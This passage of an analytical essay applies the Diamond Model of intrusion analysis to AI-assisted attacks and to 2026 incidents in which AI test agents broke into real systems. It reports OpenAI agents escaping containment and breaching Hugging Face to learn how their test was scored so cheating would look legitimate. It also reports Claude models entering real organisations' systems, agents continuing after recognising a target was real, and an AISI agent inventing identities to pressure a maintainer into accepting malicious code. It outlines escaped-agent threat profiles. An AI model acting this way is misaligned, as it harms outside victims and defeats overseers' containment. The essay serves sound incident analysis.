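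More importantly for linking attacks, the study measures risk rather than identity. It treats each account as one actor, whereas an analyst grouping attacks would want to know which accounts belonged to the same people. It also records techniques but not the finer procedures that worry Kasabji. To test his prediction, researchers would need attacks whose perpetrators are known from other evidence, some carried out with AI agents and some without, so that they could compare how often analysts group them correctly.

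The study shows that some technique labels can contribute little to grouping attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used Claude to develop malware or other capabilities. In almost half of all possible pairs of accounts, both accounts did this, which makes a match on that label very weak evidence of a common attacker. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one system to another inside a network. A match on that label would narrow the set of possible attackers more, though many attackers move this way without AI.

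### A pivot that worked

In June 2026, researchers at the threat-hunting company Hunt.io used a traditional method to find an AI-assisted operation. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes how they began with known control servers for TencShell, malware that another security company had tentatively linked to China. The servers gave a distinctive response to web requests, and a search for the same response led to 13 servers in Hong Kong, 11 of them previously unreported.

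A folder on one server was open to anyone on the internet and contained 2,431 files, including exploit scripts, stolen source code, copied login pages and logs from AI models. Hunt.io's account does not use the Diamond Model, but in the model's terms, the researchers had pivoted from infrastructure to more infrastructure, then to capabilities and victims. The victims included government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and two companies in Taiwan.

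The logs showed that Claude Code ran commands and kept sessions going, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning and wrote scripts. The human operators still left traces. They wrote their notes in Simplified Chinese and named victims' files so inconsistently that Hunt.io suspected several people were working independently. The AI systems added to the evidence by leaving hundreds of output files and a file of standing instructions for building phishing pages.

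Hunt.io was careful about what it concluded from the matches. Three of the servers shared an SSH host key, a cryptographic key that identifies a server, which is good evidence of a common operator. They also shared a security certificate, but it was the default that comes with every copy of a public scanning tool, so a grouping function that gave it a high weight would include everyone who had installed the tool. The researchers did not call the Linux malware on these servers a version of TencShell without a match in the code, and they did not name a group.

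In this case, AI did not prevent analysts from linking servers, tools and victims. The case is weaker evidence of how often they can do so, because the researchers depended on the operators' carelessness. The DFIR Report, which publishes investigations of intrusions, also benefited from an exposed server in another operation that used Claude Code. Such reports will not include attackers who secure their servers.

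### Who can see what

Kasabji expects attribution to depend increasingly on organisations with a broad view, because each party holds different evidence. The Hunt.io and GTG-1002 cases suggest that this evidence is divided as follows.

| Feature | AI provider | Victim | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Account details, instructions and working hours | Usually very little | Language, names and habits in exposed files |
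| Capability | Requests to the model and the code it returned | Exploits and malware that reached the network | Malware samples, and sometimes a whole toolkit |
| Infrastructure | Addresses from which accounts connect | Servers that contacted the network | Other servers with the same fingerprints |
| Victim | Targets that appear in requests, often many | Its own affected machines and accounts | Targets that appear in exposed files |

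An AI provider can have the widest view of attackers, but only of those who use its models directly. In the Hunt.io case, the attackers used Anthropic's software but DeepSeek's model did the reasoning, so Anthropic may have seen little of the operation. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker who routed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through another company's proxy to make them harder to trace, which left the provider with a poor view. Unit 42's view was also poor. The attacker had limited the storage of responses on the local machine, so Unit 42 could not verify how the tools had been used.

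Attacks that AI providers cannot easily link to one attacker may be getting more common. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre associates the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks with attack frameworks used alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware sends no requests to a provider. If a reseller passes many customers' requests through one account, the provider may mistake the customers for a single attacker, the kind of false grouping described in the 2013 Diamond Model paper.

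Victims lose less visibility, because an attack has to reach their networks whichever model the attacker uses. Martin adds that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. But each victim sees only its own part of a campaign, so someone has to combine evidence from different organisations to link the attacks on them.

### Two adaptations by security firms

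Some companies have changed the Diamond Model to make false groupings less likely. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes the version used by TrendAI, a business unit of the security company Trend Micro. TrendAI's analysts place each piece of evidence on a corner of the diamond and give it a standard grade. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information, including how well it ties to the attacker. A single IP address always gets D4, a poor grade, because attackers rent and share addresses. A custom-made malware loader, a program that installs other malware, gets A2.

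Analysts cannot adjust these grades during an investigation. They gain confidence only by finding evidence on several corners of the diamond, and they must also rule out the strongest alternative explanation they can build. Until then, the activity has a temporary label such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, in which "Earth" stands for espionage. A review board decides whether to give the activity a permanent name.

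The temporary labels suit attacks by AI agents because they let analysts track similar activity without attributing it to one attacker. The fixed grades seem less suitable. Hilt rates custom malware highly because it takes effort to develop and often persists across campaigns, but agents reduce that effort, as GTG-20006 showed by automating the rebuilding of its malware. TrendAI grades consistent targeting of one sector at B2, below custom malware, and if Kasabji is right, that order may need to be reversed. Hilt gives no figures on how often the method reaches the right answer, so outsiders cannot tell how much the grades help.

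The Relationship Layer from Cisco Talos addresses a different error, in which analysts mistake several groups that took part in one attack for a single group. *Defining a new methodology for modeling and tracking compartmentalized threats* (Malhotra, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company separated the two groups in the ToyMaker campaign. In 2023, attackers spent six days in a victim's network, stole passwords and installed a custom backdoor called LAGTOY. After almost three weeks without activity, someone used the stolen passwords to enter the network and launch a ransomware attack.

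The analysts concluded that a separate group, ToyMaker, had passed its access to the Cactus ransomware group, although the obvious explanation was that Cactus had done everything. The two waves shared no tools or servers, the second relied mostly on off-the-shelf programs, and nobody ever used LAGTOY. Ransomware groups also rarely wait for weeks. An earlier report by the security company Mandiant supported the conclusion because it tied the LAGTOY backdoor to a group whose break-ins often preceded other groups' ransomware.

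AI agents would weaken part of this reasoning. If both groups had used the same agent, their methods might have looked alike, and one group with a flexible agent might have looked like two. The stolen passwords and the three-week gap would still have been useful evidence, because neither depends on the style of the work.

The Relationship Layer could also help with shared agents, although Cisco Talos did not design it for them. An analyst could draw a diamond for the developer of a framework such as ARTEX and connect each attacker to it, using the existing label "purchased from" for those who bought the commercial version. The developer would then appear as a common supplier, and the analyst would need other evidence before treating the agent's users as one attacker.

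## Can the model describe an intrusion that no person intended?

Every attack described so far had people behind it who wanted to break in. *Signals in the Noise* instead applies the Diamond Model to AI systems that act outside human control. Sarah Bollinger and four colleagues published it on 23 June 2026, and believe they are the first to formally profile a non-human attacker using a threat-intelligence framework. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and digital investigation.

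They chose the Diamond Model partly because it relies on what analysts can observe, which matters when nobody can question an escaped AI system or its associates. It also works when some features are missing, so an analyst can record infrastructure and capabilities without knowing the motive. Threat-intelligence analysts already use it, too.

### Two profiles

In the first profile, an AI agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. The example is an agent at an AI lab that expects an evaluation to lead to its shutdown and copies itself to outside servers. In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to important systems and the agent exceeds its purpose. The example is a defence ministry's logistics agent that reroutes supplies to improve efficiency and leaves troops short in a war.

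| Feature | Agent that escapes | Authorised agent that exceeds its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An advanced agent, perhaps with copies, that preserves itself in order to reach some other goal | An agent that the institution deployed, optimising for a target such as cost or response time |
| Capability | Programming, planning and persuasive writing, all of which improve with more computing power | Broad access, power to make decisions, and plausible explanations for them |
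| Infrastructure | The developer's computers, then cloud services, paid accounts and outside storage | The institution's own systems and data |
| Victim | The developer, then cloud and financial companies, then the public | The institution, then its suppliers and the public |

Attribution is easy in the second profile because everyone knows which system is running. Infrastructure traces reveal little, since all the agent's access is authorised. It is harder to recognise that the agent's behaviour no longer serves the institution, which Bollinger and colleagues call a judgement rather than a technical finding. They see a small example in an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, taking the service down for 13 hours.

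Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the Diamond Model works poorly for two kinds of AI agent. An escaped agent has no human network to trace, its intent depends on training that outsiders may not see, and it could do in hours what takes human attackers weeks. An authorised agent does not intrude and may never cause a distinct incident, and its victim is the institution that operates it. Bollinger and colleagues also warn against treating AI systems as people. They use phrases such as "pursuing goals" because analysts need a vocabulary, and do not mean that AI systems have intentions as humans do.

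The paper states that nobody had confirmed a real incident of this kind. This was true of the public record, but it was out of date within a month. OpenAI's agents had already gained unauthorised internet access in May, and Anthropic's models had entered a real organisation's systems as early as April. The paper's figure for what agents could do, software tasks that take an expert about four hours, also looks dated compared with an attack that hundreds of agents kept up for days.

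### The incidents of summer 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had stopped an intrusion into its production systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but that it did not know which AI model was involved. By then, the company had removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

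The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own test agents, and on 20 July it found evidence that they had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the containment failed.

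In a technical report in August, OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignments. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Staff had investigated one earlier warning, an alert on 27 June, and traced it to an ExploitGym run, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

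OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of these runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

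The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a third set of cases on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent had escaped. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. It attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another testing organisation disclosed cases on 4 August.

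The victims therefore had very different evidence. Hugging Face could describe most of the attack but not who was behind it, while two of Anthropic's victims did not know that an intrusion had occurred. The maintainer AISI's agent approached saw what looked like several people.

### A diamond for the Hugging Face intrusion

The table describes the moment when an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI used the Diamond Model in its account, so the placements in the table are an interpretation.

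| Feature | What Hugging Face reported on 16 July | What later reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An autonomous agent system using an unknown model | AI agents taking a test at OpenAI |
| Capability | A malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's systems to run code | The flaw was previously unknown |
| Infrastructure | Short-lived sandboxes and public services | OpenAI's research systems, and accounts and applications belonging to others |
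| Victim | A server process that handles datasets | Agents ran code on 41 of these in total |
| Time and phase | Over a weekend, exploitation | The afternoon of 11 July |
| Result and direction | Success, from infrastructure to victim | Nothing new |
| Methodology | Exploiting a public-facing application | Nothing new |
| Resources | Unknown | Credentials exposed online, OpenAI's computing power and information from other agents |
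| Social-political | Unknown | The agents wanted information about their test |

The two companies filled in the adversary vertex by comparing infrastructure, which is ordinary pivoting and worked even though the attacker was not human. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in someone else's account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

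The problems that Bollinger and colleagues predicted were milder than they expected. Speed was an issue, since the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code in one process to administrator access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, far too many for anyone to enter by hand, but the company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline in hours. The attack therefore created a lot of work for analysts, but the concept of an event still applied.

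The attackers also had a network, made up of agents rather than people. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, some of which the investigators could trace from agent to agent.

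Even the agents' intent was easier to discern than that of most human hackers, because the investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI first described the aim as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The investigation was independent, but OpenAI could redact its findings. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the material because there was too much for them to read. Only OpenAI held the transcripts, so Hugging Face had to work without them.

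### The model, the developer or nobody?

The choice of adversary changes the rest of the diamond. If OpenAI was the adversary, its research systems were Type 1 infrastructure, which the adversary controls. If the agents were the adversary, those systems were Type 2 infrastructure, with OpenAI as the unwitting intermediary. In that case, OpenAI was also a victim, because the agents took over parts of its network.

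OpenAI was not the adversary, though there is a reasonable case for naming it, because it built the models, set the task, switched off safeguards and paid for the computers. It did not choose Hugging Face as a target, and it gained nothing from the intrusion, so it was not an adversary customer either. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct by AIs "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted. A developer can be at fault for an intrusion without being its adversary. The AI Incident Database records separately who developed a system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, and it lists OpenAI in all three roles.

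An analyst who entered GPT-5.6 Sol as the adversary would link the customers who use it every day to the attack. Entering a single agent would be too narrow, because agents reused what others left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. The agents also did not all behave alike. The LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one that judged the attack malicious and did not take part.

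Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the event an "accidental cyberattack", which would suggest leaving the adversary feature blank. But a blank in the Diamond Model means that the analyst does not yet know who the adversary is, so it would send people looking for a culprit who does not exist.

The best entry is probably the group of agents that took part, labeled by the test they were running. This identifies what carried out the attack and leaves room to record OpenAI's responsibility separately.

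### Do the axioms still hold?

Axiom 2 still holds, because one intrusion without a purposeful adversary would not show that no such adversaries exist. Axiom 1 is harder to satisfy because it requires an intended goal, though that goal need not be to harm the victim. OpenAI gave its agents the goal of passing a test, and the agents treated breaking into Hugging Face as a step towards it. The axiom holds if "intended" means only that a goal explains and predicts the behaviour, but if intending requires a mind, the axiom may fail for any step that no person chose.

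The incidents differ more in whether the agents recognised that they lacked permission. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the Hugging Face attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." That agent paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

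Anthropic's three models had been told that nothing around them was real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real company, but never stopped because of it. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from poor evidence that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. AISI cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An analyst should therefore judge the intent behind each event separately and assign a confidence value to that judgement, rather than assume one motive for "rogue AI".

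Axiom 6, that there is always a relationship between adversary and victim, fits the Hugging Face case well. The agents inferred that the company held information they needed, which made it a victim of interest. This contradicts the profile of the escaped agent, in which victims are incidental.

The relationship is much weaker in Anthropic's cases. One company became a victim because it shared its name with a fictional company in the test. Another was a security firm that scans new software for malware. Claude had published a malicious package meant for a fictional company, the firm's scanner ran it automatically, and Claude used the credentials it received to go further into the firm's systems. Axiom 6 still holds, but only because it counts even a fleeting or indirect relationship. The axiom could also mislead, because the firm might reasonably have assumed that someone had targeted it for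 its security work, when Claude had not known that it existed.

### Adversary or accident?

One argument for calling any source of an attack an adversary is that victims and analysts have to start work before they know what they are facing, including whether anyone intended the attack. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" on 16 July, and it would have needed to close the same holes and replace the same credentials if criminals had been responsible.

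The agents also adapted as an adversary would. After they caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Those repairs might have been enough for an ordinary fault, but on 8 July agents looked for and found another way to the internet.

The argument for treating such events as accidents is that developers can make the most useful fixes. OpenAI could give its agents solvable tasks, and Anthropic could check that its simulations were closed. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. The standard diamond has no entry for such causes. An impossible task does not count as a resource, because the agents did not need it to break in. Calling the AI an adversary could also draw attention away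 from the people who ran the test.

The word "accident" is convenient for developers. It fits the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour much less well because the model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

An analyst does not have to choose one view for the whole investigation. The analyst can record the agents as the adversary, put "AI system chose" in the decision entry suggested earlier for GTG-1002, and add an entry naming the developer as the party able to stop them. Knowing who can stop the agents matters in practice. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, a remedy almost as simple as the phone call to the Berferd hackers' mothers. Hugging Face could not have asked for the same on 16 July because it did not know whom to contact.
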